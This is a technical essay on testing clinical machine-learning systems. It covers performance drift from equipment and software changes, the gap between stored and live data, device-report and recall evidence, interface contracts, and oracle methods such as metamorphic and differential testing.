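With the version-specific thresholds, Mia would have recalled 16,033 fewer women than with the supplier's original threshold, and missed 21 more cancers. The recall rate of 13.0% was still above the 9% that UK standards accept for two readers with an arbitrator. The 303 cancers are those that screening had found. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 cancers that appeared between screening rounds, though nobody knows how many of those flagged cancers further tests would have found.

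Recalibration also takes data. Few cancers had accumulated since the upgrade, so the researchers gave the supplier 35 more cases from one of the upgraded machines. At this service's rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 examinations, collecting 35 takes more than 4,000 examinations.

The problem was not visible in the AUC, which was an excellent 0.95 on the full dataset even though the supplier's threshold would have recalled almost half the women. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, make the same point about new scanners and image-processing updates, which can do harm even when a model's AUC does not fall. They propose a method that recalibrates a model's scores automatically.

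### Other machines and other versions

The Scottish study covered one product in one region, but the conditions for a similar problem exist across the UK. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected image headers from 498 mammography systems. Each of the seven machine models had between two and seven versions of its workstation software in use. Radiation doses on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard, and one clinic had image processing labelled with its own name. The audit did not run AI on these images, so it shows how much the settings vary but not how often the variation changes a recall decision.

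It can be hard even to establish which version caused a problem. Mackenzie and colleagues identify the Scottish upgrade as version 1.10.0.412, while the Scottish researchers describe a change from 1.7 to 1.8. The audit's summary of the release notes for version 1.10.0.412 lists a higher dose for small breasts and optional changes to the appearance of the breast edge and implants. A hospital reading that summary would have had little reason to expect recalls to triple. According to the audit, manufacturers' release notes are not always comprehensive.

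Newer evidence from Switzerland shows that a change of machine can also lower a model's scores. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. The product scores each examination from 0 to 100, and the best single threshold for all three types was 23. At that threshold, it flagged 23.5% of examinations from the Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from the Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machines, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens machines. The difference in average scores remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other factors.

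The best separate thresholds were 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens. These thresholds cut the share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the program still missed 8 of the 33 Philips cancers. The researchers suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the program altogether. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. One of the six screening sites replaced its machine during the study. If a site moved to a machine whose images score lower and kept its old threshold, the program would flag fewer women, and staff might mistake this for an improvement.

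A large stored dataset may not represent these differences well. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* breaks down about 40,000 mammography examinations by equipment software, and a single combination of versions accounts for 45.8% of them. An average result on that dataset would depend heavily on that combination, which might no longer be in use.

### The same code on another platform

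The software that runs a model can also affect its output when the input is identical. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Environment Configurations on the Stability of AI-Enabled Systems*, using 30 open-source projects, none of them a health system. They ran each project 50 times on a baseline platform and 50 times on each of seven others that differed from it in one respect. They compared a measure of each project's model performance, such as the F-score, and counted a change if it was statistically significant and more than negligible in size.

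| Change from the baseline | Projects with a significant change in model performance |
|---|---|
| Linux to macOS | 7 of 30 |
| Linux to Windows | 6 of 30 |
| AMD64 to ARM64 processor | 6 of 30 |
| Python 3.7 to 3.8 | 5 of 30 |
| Ubuntu Linux 16.04 to 20.04 | 3 of 30 |
| Ubuntu Linux 16.04 to 18.04 | 0 of 30 |
| Python 3.7 to 3.6 | 0 of 30 |

Performance was 4.21% lower on Windows on average, and most of the other average changes were 2% or less. Rahman and colleagues think the Python version probably affects performance because the installer selects different library versions for each one. Their scripts run whole machine-learning tasks, which can include training, so some of the trained models may have differed slightly between platforms. A hospital that installs an already trained model would probably see fewer changes.

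The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. Average performance differed slightly between Python 3.6 and 3.7 in 24 of the 30 projects, although the researchers describe the results as identical. Random variation between runs may explain these differences. The average can also stay the same when individual results change, because one patient's result may become wrong while another's becomes right. A hospital therefore has to compare outputs patient by patient to show that a platform change is harmless.

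### A new record system

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units, which changed the identifiers for its measurements. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, used 21,877 intensive-care stays from this hospital to test how such a change affects a model. They trained models to predict from the first 24 hours of data whether a patient would die in intensive care, and retrained them for each test year on data from all the earlier years.

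The AUC of one model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. The model had learned to use item 211, which was now empty, and had no training examples with item 220045. The software treated the gap as if nobody had measured the patient's heart rate. More than 90% of the hourly values in this dataset were missing anyway, so a check for missing data could easily have missed a few more empty columns. When the models were retrained, only one of the four types began to recover, and that took about two years of new data.

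The most effective remedy was to group the 181 original input items into 68 clinical concepts, so that items 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate. The random forest's largest drop then shrank to 0.06. Experts had to write these groups by hand for this one database, and an automatic method based on the items' text descriptions did not restore the random forest's performance.

An ordinary model-level test would have hidden much of the problem. Nestor and colleagues' random forest had an AUC of 0.82 when they shuffled the years together before dividing the data into training and test sets. When they tested it on future years, its AUC averaged 0.76 and varied widely from year to year. Models have improved a great deal since these results were published in 2019, but even a much better model can't use a heart rate that the pipeline doesn't supply.

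### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Many hospital alerts follow written rules rather than a learned model. They fail in ways similar to learned models, but the exact cause is easier to find because people can read the rules. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It estimated the number of missing or extra alerts from the usual daily pattern. One patient can trigger the same alert several times, so the number of patients affected was lower than these estimates.

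| Alert | What changed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code went from 40 to 7099 | 9,774 alerts missing over more than three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking to the rule and left their values blank | 176,708 alerts missing over 850 days |
| All reminders | An upgrade included a code clean-up that was meant to have no effect | 859,182 extra alerts within a few days |
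| Aspirin or similar drugs for heart disease | An outside drug-classification service failed after a server restart | 69,592 extra alerts over 19 days |

A simple test on the day of the change would have missed the amiodarone fault. Existing patients kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the alert applied only after a year on the drug, so no alerts were missing for the first year. The number of alerts then declined slowly as new patients replaced old ones. A researcher discovered the fault by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the system. A tester would have needed an invented patient with the new code and a year of treatment already on record to catch it in November 2009.

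The hospital's manual change log had no entry for the edit to the lead alert, and the automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what happened. They suspect that someone opened the wrong rule. If so, a test of the rule that the person meant to edit would have found nothing wrong.

Staff noticed the extra alerts almost immediately, especially a mammogram recommendation for a two-month-old boy, but nobody reported the missing ones. In a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 of 29 hospital information officers said their organisations had experienced alert failures. Eighteen blamed software upgrades and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields (they could name several causes). The sample was small and not representative, but later work found similar patterns elsewhere. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018)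 reports the same recurring causes across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures that involved how a patient takes a drug, many of them due to faulty code lists.

A missing input can be even harder to notice with a learned model. The amiodarone rule produced no alert when it could not find the code, whereas a model usually fills in a value and returns a plausible score.

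### Does changing anything change everything?

The machine-learning principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which comes from Sculley and colleagues, describes these problems. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini, 2025), a review of 124 papers, restates it. The main reason is *entanglement*, which means that a model mixes its inputs, so the effect of each one depends on the others. Suppose a sepsis model gives equal weight to lactate and blood pressure. If the lactate measurements become less reliable, retraining will probably shift weight towards blood pressure. A patient with low blood pressure and normal lactate then gets a higher score, although nobody changed the blood-pressure data.

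The review describes two further problems. In a *correction cascade*, improving one component makes the whole system less accurate. For example, a hospital might subtract 10 percentage points from a model's risk estimates because they are too high. If the supplier then fixes the model, the hospital's estimates become 10 points too low. An *undeclared consumer* is a program that uses a model's output without the model's maintainers knowing. For instance, a bed-planning tool might read the sepsis scores, and a new threshold or scale could disrupt it.

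Some software changes do not affect a model's output, so the principle is not literally true. A model with no random element gives the same score for the same input on the same software and hardware, which lets a tester show that some changes do not matter. For a change to the data pipeline, the tester runs stored raw records through the old and new versions and compares the inputs that reach the model. If those inputs are identical and everything after that point is unchanged, the decisions for those records are identical too. This test would have immediately revealed the switch from item 211 to item 220045.

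If the test finds no difference in 3,000 random records, the change could still affect up to about 0.1% of all records, at the 95% confidence level. For a registry with 300,000 pathology reports a year, that is up to 300 reports. A random sample may also miss a rare group of records, so the tester should add cases for every rule and code list, including some that the change was not supposed to touch. A change can have effects its developer did not intend, as happened with the clean-up that caused 859,182 extra alerts.

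A library update may change every score slightly without changing any decision. Let s be the old score, s′ the new score and τ the threshold. If no score moves by more than ε, then

|s′ − s| ≤ ε and |s − τ| > ε ⟹ s and s′ are on the same side of τ.

With ε = 0.001 and a threshold of 0.5, only patients with old scores between 0.499 and 0.501 could get a different decision. If no test record has an old score in that range, the update changed none of the decisions for the test records.

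Equipment software is much harder to check in this way. To produce images of the same woman with both versions, a clinic needs the unprocessed X-ray data, which Mackenzie and colleagues report that clinics rarely keep. Staff can X-ray a standard test object before and after an upgrade, but it does not look much like a breast, and the software may process it differently. Some upgrades cannot be reversed, so a clinic that discovers a problem afterwards may have to adjust the model's threshold or stop using the model. For the Philips machines in Switzerland, a new threshold was not enough.

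## Is testing the model alone enough?

The failures in Scotland and Boston began outside the model, which seems to confirm the Norwegian testers' claim that tests of a model in isolation are insufficient. But a collection of failures does not show how much a model test normally misses. Set out as an argument, the claim has three premises:

1. Stored test data reach the model by a different route from live data.
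2. The harm from a model's error depends on what the rest of the system does with it.
3. Parts that each pass their own tests can fail together.

Conclusion: passing model-level tests does not show that the system is acceptable.

Any one of the premises is enough to establish the conclusion if its effect is large enough to matter, so the disagreement is mostly about how large these effects are.

### Two routes from one hospital record

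*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the route data take to the model matters at University of Michigan Health, a hospital system with more than 1,000 beds. The model estimates each inpatient's risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that attacks the bowel, and updates the estimate daily. It is a logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs, converted into a probability) with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the patient has had a particular drug. The researchers trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, including 1,589 in which the patient became infected.

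The training data came from a research data warehouse. Each night a program copied entries from the hospital's record system into a second database, and another program later reorganised them for the warehouse. An entry usually took between a day and a week to arrive. This was too slow for a daily risk score, so the team built a second, live route. Custom web services delivered current medications, vital signs and locations within eight hours, the length of a nursing shift, while older history still came from the warehouse. The warehouse route identified inpatients by administrative codes for patient type, while the live route used the hospital's running census.

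From 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021, the model scored patients through the live route in a silent deployment, meaning that no clinician saw the scores. The researchers then extracted the same 26,864 stays from the warehouse and ran the model on them again. They also had results for 25,341 stored stays from the year before.

| Period | Route | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
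| 2020–21 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an infection and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For each stay, the researchers used the patient's highest daily predicted probability.

These three rows make it possible to separate two causes. Let p be a performance measure, D_ret the stored data from 2019–20, D′_ret the stored data from 2020–21 and D_pro the live data from 2020–21. The *performance gap* Δ is

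Δ = p(D_ret) − p(D_pro) = [p(D_ret) − p(D′_ret)] + [p(D′_ret) − p(D_pro)]

The first bracket compares two years by the same route. It measures *temporal shift*, the effect of changes in patients and care. The second bracket compares the same stays by two routes, so it measures infrastructure shift. For the two measures (with the sign of the Brier score reversed, so that a positive gap means worse performance) the result is:

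| Measure | Gap | Temporal shift | Infrastructure shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.011 | −0.005 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

Infrastructure shift was the main cause of the gap in AUC, but temporal shift accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gap in the Brier score. Ötles and colleagues acknowledge this in their results, but still conclude that infrastructure shift was the main cause of the gap. The stored data were also misleading about the direction of change. Yearly tests on the warehouse data would have shown the AUC rising slightly, from 0.778 to 0.783, while on live data it was lower than either figure.

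The fall in AUC was small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the data are compatible with no fall at all. The part due to infrastructure was not statistically significant either. Only 188 patients in the live year became infected, which limits the precision of these estimates. The alerts would have changed more noticeably. At a fixed threshold, 3.6% of flagged patients (one in 28) turned out to have the infection in the stored data from 2019–20, compared with 2.6% (one in 38) in the live data. The researchers do not separate the two causes for this difference.

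Neither Brier score is good. With 0.7% of patients infected, a program that predicted a 0.7% risk for every patient would have a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's risk scores helped rank patients but were far too high to use as probabilities.

The averages also did not show that, for 46 stays (0.2%), the highest scores from the two routes differed by more than 0.5. In 41 of these, the live route had failed to run on many of the patient's days in hospital. It produced no scores on 10 days of the study, and a fault in the feed of admissions and transfers delayed some data for weeks. A test on warehouse data would not reveal such gaps, because the late data had arrived by the time anyone extracted them.

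To find out which inputs caused the loss, the team replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version. They did this for the first half of the study, when the live AUC was 0.769. Replacing the medication history raised it to 0.787, current medications to 0.774 and locations in the hospital to 0.772. Replacing the vital signs lowered it slightly, to 0.766. The effect of the medication history is surprising because it concerns earlier stays, but the live route had to combine two sources to cover the days that had not yet reached the warehouse, and it identified earlier inpatient stays by codes that can change later.

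Some of the differences were avoidable. Both routes received the same location codes but processed them inconsistently, and sharing code between them would fix this. Others arose because the record keeps changing. Doctors cancel drug orders, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. The team therefore used drugs given instead of drugs ordered, because staff revise those entries less often. Ötles and colleagues also want a way to recover what a hospital database contained at any past moment. A tester could then give the model exactly the inputs it would have received live, and a model-level test would miss much less.

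One model at one hospital in a pandemic year is too little evidence to tell how large the gap usually is. A changed route can have a much larger effect, as when the Scottish X-ray upgrade roughly tripled the recall rate.

### What happens to a wrong answer

Suppose a model misses 100 of 1,000 cancers on mammograms. In one clinic, a radiologist reads every image without seeing the model's result and finds 80 of the 100. In a second clinic, nobody reads the images that the model has cleared. In a third, the radiologist sees the model's all-clear first, looks less carefully and finds only 50 of the 100. The model's sensitivity is 90% in all three clinics, but the clinics miss 20, 100 and 50 cancers respectively.

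The most direct measurement of this effect comes from self-driving cars. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three publicly available neural networks that steer a car using images from a front camera. In *offline testing*, a form of model-level testing, a network receives a fixed sequence of images, and the tester compares its steering angles with the correct ones. In *online testing*, a form of system-level testing, the network drives a simulated car in a *closed loop*, where each steering angle moves the car and its new position determines the next image.

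The researchers first checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. They matched 92 simulated drives with similar stretches of real road and compared each network's average errors on the two. For two networks, Autumn and Komanda, the errors agreed to within 2.5° in more than 95% of the pairs. For the third, Chauffeur, they agreed that closely in only 66%, and its errors tended to be larger on simulated images.

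They then generated 90 scenarios that together included every pair of settings, such as rain and a curved road, at least once. A network failed offline if its average steering error was 2.5° or more, and online if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

| Network | Failed both tests | Failed only online | Failed only offline | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 | 40 | 1 | 13 |
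| Chauffeur | 15 | 57 | 0 | 18 |
| Komanda | 23 | 53 | 1 | 13 |

The car strayed too far in 224 of the 270 runs, and offline testing had flagged only 74 of them. The other 150 looked acceptable on fixed images. In one scenario, the network's error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Small errors in the same direction accumulate. A car that travels at speed v with its direction wrong by an angle θ moves sideways by about

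v × t × sin θ

in time t. At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), an uncorrected error of 1° moves it a metre in about seven seconds. In the offline test, the next image comes from a correctly driven car, so the drift never begins.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of thresholds. Ul Haq and colleagues set the offline threshold at 2.5° because an error of that size moves a car a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, the slowest speed they used on normal roads. At 60 km/h, the same error moves the car two metres in that time, so the offline test was lenient on faster cars. They state that halving the offline threshold would change the counts but still leave many disagreements.

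The numbers do not transfer to hospitals. A steering network changes its own next input many times a second, and the simulation had no driver to take over. A mammography program has no such loop, because its score for one woman does not alter the next woman's image. Some other health software does affect its own later inputs. A program that recommends insulin doses affects the next glucose reading, and if it recommends slightly too much every time, the errors add up in one patient. A sepsis alarm leads to treatment, which changes the blood results used for the next score. A cancer registry would have a slow loop if coders accepted a model's suggestions and developers later retrained the model on those codes.

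A human reviewer can correct a model's wrong output but can also get used to agreeing with the model. In a health system, the two kinds of test could therefore disagree in either direction, whereas nearly all the disagreements in the driving experiment were in one direction. Errors can still build up over time in the same patient, as they did in the driving experiment, and a test that treats every case as independent cannot detect them.

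### Faults reported in medical devices

More direct evidence about health care comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and publishes reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. *From model failure to system harm* describes 266 such reports about devices that use machine learning. Harm occurred in 16% of them, effects on care delivery in 9% and near misses in 4%.

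Of the 266 reports, 218 (82%) mainly concerned the capture of data by the device, and only 25 mainly concerned an algorithm that processed its data wrongly. Many of the failures to capture data were mechanical, such as a scanner arm that moved without a command. In only 15 of the 218 cases did the device capture wrong data, such as an image with part of the breast cut off. However, one type of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Without that machine, 82 reports remain, and at most 25 of them (30%) were about algorithm errors, so most of the remaining problems still arose elsewhere.

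Problems with the way people used a device were rare but more often harmful than device faults. Of the 18 reports of these problems, 10 described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about device faults. In five cases, a home heart monitor reported a normal rhythm while its user was having a heart attack. The monitor detects irregular rhythms and was never meant to detect heart attacks, so its reading may have been correct. A model-level test would have counted the reading as a success, but one user delayed seeking help because of it.

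Studies of recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a device, cover more recent products. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found 113 recalls of 40 of them. Software issues caused 85 of the recalls. Some of these faults were clearly outside any learned model. One product could show a different patient's scan when a doctor compared images, two could display images flipped, and others failed to transmit data properly.

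Other recall studies use categories that mix the model with the software around it. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, attribute 68 of 162 recalls (42%) to software design, a label that could cover a badly trained model or a badly programmed screen. The stated cause was a software change, or poor control of such changes, in only seven recalls, but manufacturers were still investigating another 37. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, place 109 of 182 recall events under diagnostic or measurement errors. A wrong measurement may come from the model, the sensor or the display. In the same study, 43% of the recall events came within a year of FDA clearance, so the tests before clearance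 had either missed those faults or not covered them.

Of these studies, Lee and colleagues' includes the most recalled devices (60 out of 950), but the most recent one better indicates where problems arise. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices. The most frequently reported problems with the recalled devices concerned use (12 devices), software (11) and output (10). Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products. A system with more parts can fail in more ways, although hardware also breaks for reasons unrelated to a model.

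None of these figures is a failure rate. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counts more than 1,460 adverse events from 2015 to 2024, about 92% of them malfunctions, but a rate would also require the number of times people used the devices. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, it is unclear how well the FDA's reporting system captures problems with AI devices. The reports probably understate model errors in particular. Staff notice at once when a scanner arm moves by itself, but a tumour that a model misses may not be found for years, and even then nobody may connect it with the model.

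### Two correct parts that fail together

The device reports show that faults outside the model can reach patients. This is a slightly different problem from correct parts failing when they are combined. For example, a program that displays the wrong patient's scan is itself faulty, and a good test of that program alone could find the fault.

In this invented example, no part of the system is faulty. A hospital's sepsis model calculates a new score whenever a measurement arrives. A separate alarm program sounds when two scores in a row are 0.5 or higher, so that a single odd measurement does not set it off. The model's developers tested it on stored records and found it accurate. The alarm's developers tested their program with one score per hour, and it met its specification.

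One night, a patient's blood result arrives at 2:00 and produces a score of 0.8. The next measurement is at 6:00, when the score rises to 0.85 and the alarm sounds. A model-level test would count this patient as detected at 2:00, but the nurse learns about her four hours later. The alarm program relied on scores arriving at regular intervals, and nobody had told the model's developers. A system-level test would reveal the delay if it reproduced the timing of real measurements, but not if it supplied a new measurement every hour.

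### The case for model-level tests

Model-level tests have large practical advantages, the first being that they take less time. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the driving study, rates the execution time of offline testing as low and that of online testing as high. In the later study, a single simulated scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes, and the experiments needed about 350 hours of simulation for just over 700 scenarios. System-level tests at a cancer registry also take up the time of trained coders. A model-level test on stored records is much faster, and testers can repeat it on identical data whenever the model changes.

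Model-level tests take fewer resources than system-level tests, which is a good reason to run them first and to run more of them. Testers could also skip some system-level tests if they knew when the two kinds would agree. Ul Haq and colleagues tried to predict agreement with a program that learns rules from test results, using features such as the weather and the shape of the road. No rule was right more than about 71% of the time, and the rules differed from one network to another, so model-level testing could not show which system-level tests were unnecessary.

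Stored data also contain more rare cases. The live year in Michigan produced 188 infections, whereas the training data contained 1,589. For a rare tumour, a single hospital might need decades to see as many cases as a stored collection holds. But testers can use stored records of rare cases to test the whole system without waiting for new patients, provided the records enter where live data would, rather than directly into the model.

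When a whole system gives a wrong result, any part may be responsible, and a model-level test can narrow the search. The Michigan team used such a test to find the troublesome medication data, keeping the model fixed and exchanging its inputs. They could do this only because they had already run the live route and had its data to exchange.

Another argument for testing the model alone is that bad results offline predicted bad results online. Of the 76 runs in which a steering network failed the offline test, 74 also failed in the simulator, and the researchers attributed the two exceptions to roads that were too short for the car to drift further. A failed model-level test is therefore a good reason to stop before spending money on a system-level one. But 74 out of 76 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the car strayed too far in 83% of all runs. Passes matter more when deciding whether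 to release a system, and of the 194 runs in which the networks passed the offline test, 150 (77%) failed online.

Testers can make model-level tests harder by adding errors to stored data or changing the mix of patients to imitate a new hospital. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that in studies of this kind, researchers list the possible failures when they design the test. Such tests are worth running, but they depend on someone's foresight. To simulate the new X-ray software in Scotland, a tester would have needed to know how it would change the images, and the release notes gave little indication of that.

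### Could strict contracts replace system-level tests?

The most ambitious alternative to system-level testing is an *interface contract*, which states precisely what one part of a system must deliver and what the next part may assume. For a laboratory value, it might specify the code, the unit, the permitted range, the maximum age and what to send when the value is missing. Software can check many of these conditions on every message.

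In theory, contracts could make system-level tests unnecessary. Let A be a set of conditions on the model's input and G a guarantee about its output. Suppose that

- the data pipeline always delivers inputs that satisfy A,
- the model's output satisfies G whenever its input satisfies A, and
- the rest of the system is safe whenever the model's output satisfies G.

It follows that the whole system is safe, and different teams can check the three statements separately. The reasoning is valid, and such contracts would have prevented some real failures. A contract that specified the identifier for heart rate would have raised an error as soon as the Boston hospital changed its record system. In the sepsis example, a clause requiring a score every hour would have exposed the mismatch between the two programs before anyone installed them.

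But somebody has to know that the clause is needed. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports that model developers often do not learn the context and requirements of the system that will contain their model. It proposes a common vocabulary that model developers and the people building the system can use to agree on requirements and plan tests. For example, a model that has to run alongside other programs may face limits on its running time and computing power. A shared vocabulary makes it more likely that someone will ask how often scores arrive, but it does not guarantee that they will ask every necessary question.

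Learned models add another difficulty because their guarantees are statistical. A claim that a model finds 90% of cancers describes its performance on a population of images, and no check on a single image can establish that the image comes from that population. A mammogram taken after the Scottish upgrade could have the right format, size and labels and still get a score that was too high. In Michigan, a drug order could be correct when the live route delivered it and wrong the next day, after a doctor had cancelled it, yet pass any reasonable format check both times.

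A contract can include statistical conditions, such as a limit on how far the share of flagged patients may move in a month. Checking such a condition requires live data from the assembled system, so the contract itself makes system-level testing necessary. The last of the three statements also covers the people who use the output. No clause can ensure that a radiologist will look closely at an image the model has already cleared. The only way to find out is to observe radiologists using the system.

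The evidence therefore still supports the original conclusion that a model can pass all its own tests inside an unacceptable system. It does not show that model-level results are generally a poor guide to live performance. In Michigan, the AUC on one year's stored data was within about 0.01 of the next year's live AUC. Only the driving experiment counted the failures that system-level tests found and model-level tests missed, and its closed loop makes it an extreme case, so a hospital cannot base its testing budget on that figure. A hospital has better reason to spend heavily on system-level tests when the model's inputs come through a newly built route, when its outputs affect its later inputs, or when nobody reviews a case before the system acts on it.

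## Deciding whether a test has passed when the right answer is unknown

A tester can work out the right answer under the registry's written rules by hand and use it as the test oracle. For a learned model, often nobody knows the right answer, which software testers call the *oracle problem*. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) repeat an old remark that nobody would need to write such programs if people already knew the correct answers.

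### Why the answer is missing

Experts disagree about the right answer. Suppose the reference answers come from a coder who is wrong on 3% of pathology reports. A perfect model would then agree with the coder on only 97%, while a model that had learned the coder's mistakes would score 100%. A second coder helps find the doubtful reports, but if the two disagree about a borderline tumour, someone still has to choose the reference answer.

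Other answers arrive late. A cancer that screening misses may surface up to two years later, so a tester who runs a new program on this month's mammograms cannot yet count the cancers it missed. By then, the clinic may have upgraded its X-ray machines.

Some models also give different answers to the same input. Large language models, for example, usually choose each word partly at random. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that correct behaviour must then often be defined statistically rather than as a single expected value. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) reports that when several language models were run three times on identical inputs, up to 25% of the answers differed between runs. With some settings, one model gave the same answers twice. The models were classifying software tests, so the 25% figure does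 not show how much a medical coding model would vary.

The three main substitutes for a known answer are metamorphic relations, differential testing and statistical oracles. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, suggests asking, for any oracle, what a tester would cite to defend its verdict.

### Metamorphic relations

A *metamorphic relation* describes how the output should respond to a known change in the input. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose 12 such relations for intensive care. For a risk model f, a patient record x and a change φ that should not lower the risk, the relation is

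f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε

where ε is a small tolerance, such as 0.01. If φ raises a patient's lactate to a level typical of septic shock, the predicted risk of death may rise or stay the same, but it should not fall from 0.30 to 0.20. The tester does not need to know whether the patient died. Other changes, such as a different entry for the type of intensive-care unit, should leave the score almost the same.

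Wu and colleagues tried five relations on three models that predict heart disease, using 61 test patients. The models had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.90, yet they often violated the relations:

| Change to the record | Expected effect on risk | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age up 5 years | No fall | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Resting blood pressure up 15 mmHg | No fall | 67% | 31% | 49% |
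| Cholesterol up 30 mg/dl | No fall | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| ST depression (a warning sign on a heart trace) up 1 | No fall | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Sex swapped | No change | 87% | 64% | 28% |

A violation can come from the model, the data or the relation itself. The last relation is doubtful, because men and women of the same age differ in their risk of heart disease and a good model should reflect that. Clinicians had not yet reviewed any of the relations.

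The result for ST depression is stranger because, as Wu and colleagues explain, the logistic regression had learned a negative weight for it, so a worse heart trace lowered the predicted risk. One possible reason is that the labels were reversed. The pilot counts 54.5% of the patients as having heart disease, whereas the original dataset has 139 patients with the disease out of 303 (46%). If the labels were reversed, the models had learned to predict the absence of disease. Their AUCs would be just as high, so the metamorphic test would have revealed a serious error that the AUCs could not.

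The pilot's planted fault is less convincing. Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of every blood pressure and retrained the models, and the AUC changed by at most 0.007. The metamorphic test reacted only because its range check rejected every record, since a blood pressure of −130 is impossible. A simple range check on the input would have rejected the same records.

Metamorphic relations miss errors that leave the direction of the response correct. A model that gives every patient the same score passes all the relations above, because its output never changes. Jung and Chang (2026), in *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, describe a similar gap with mathematical word problems. A model that repeats a memorised answer passes every test in which the answer should stay the same. Only a test in which the answer should change can expose it, although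 such tests added little in their experiment. Someone testing a coding model should therefore reorder the sentences of a report and expect the same code, but also replace "left breast" with "right breast" and expect a different one.

Testers may also struggle to decide how much change to tolerate. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares language models with clinicians on cases in which the patient's gender or the writing style changed but the clinical content did not. The models changed their treatment advice more than the clinicians did. But when a language model summarised the case, only the clinicians' decisions shifted. Since experts also break the "no change" rule, their rate of change is a fairer standard than zero. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) applies this standard to triage advice, with physicians as the benchmark. Testers can also use metamorphic relations to compare two versions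 of a model.

### Two programs that should agree

*Differential testing* means giving the same input to two programs that should produce the same output. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) points out that matching outputs only suggest that both are right.

Agreement between programs is stronger evidence that a result is correct when the programs don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two programs gives a wrong result for 2% of messages. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only about 0.04% of messages, and comparing their results exposes nearly all the errors. If the errors come from a part the programs share, both are wrong on the same 2%, and the comparison exposes none of them. Mughal and Bilal therefore rank an independently developed program as the strongest reference and a set of programs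 written by one language model as the weakest. They base this ranking on a conceptual argument, not on measured error rates.

Rule-based programs and learned models tend to fail for different reasons, which makes them a promising pair to compare. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) describes a cancer registry in British Columbia that had rule-based software for its pathology reports and then deployed a deep-learning model. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares how language models and fixed rules apply clinical guidelines to the same inputs.

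### A differential test of the Norwegian rules

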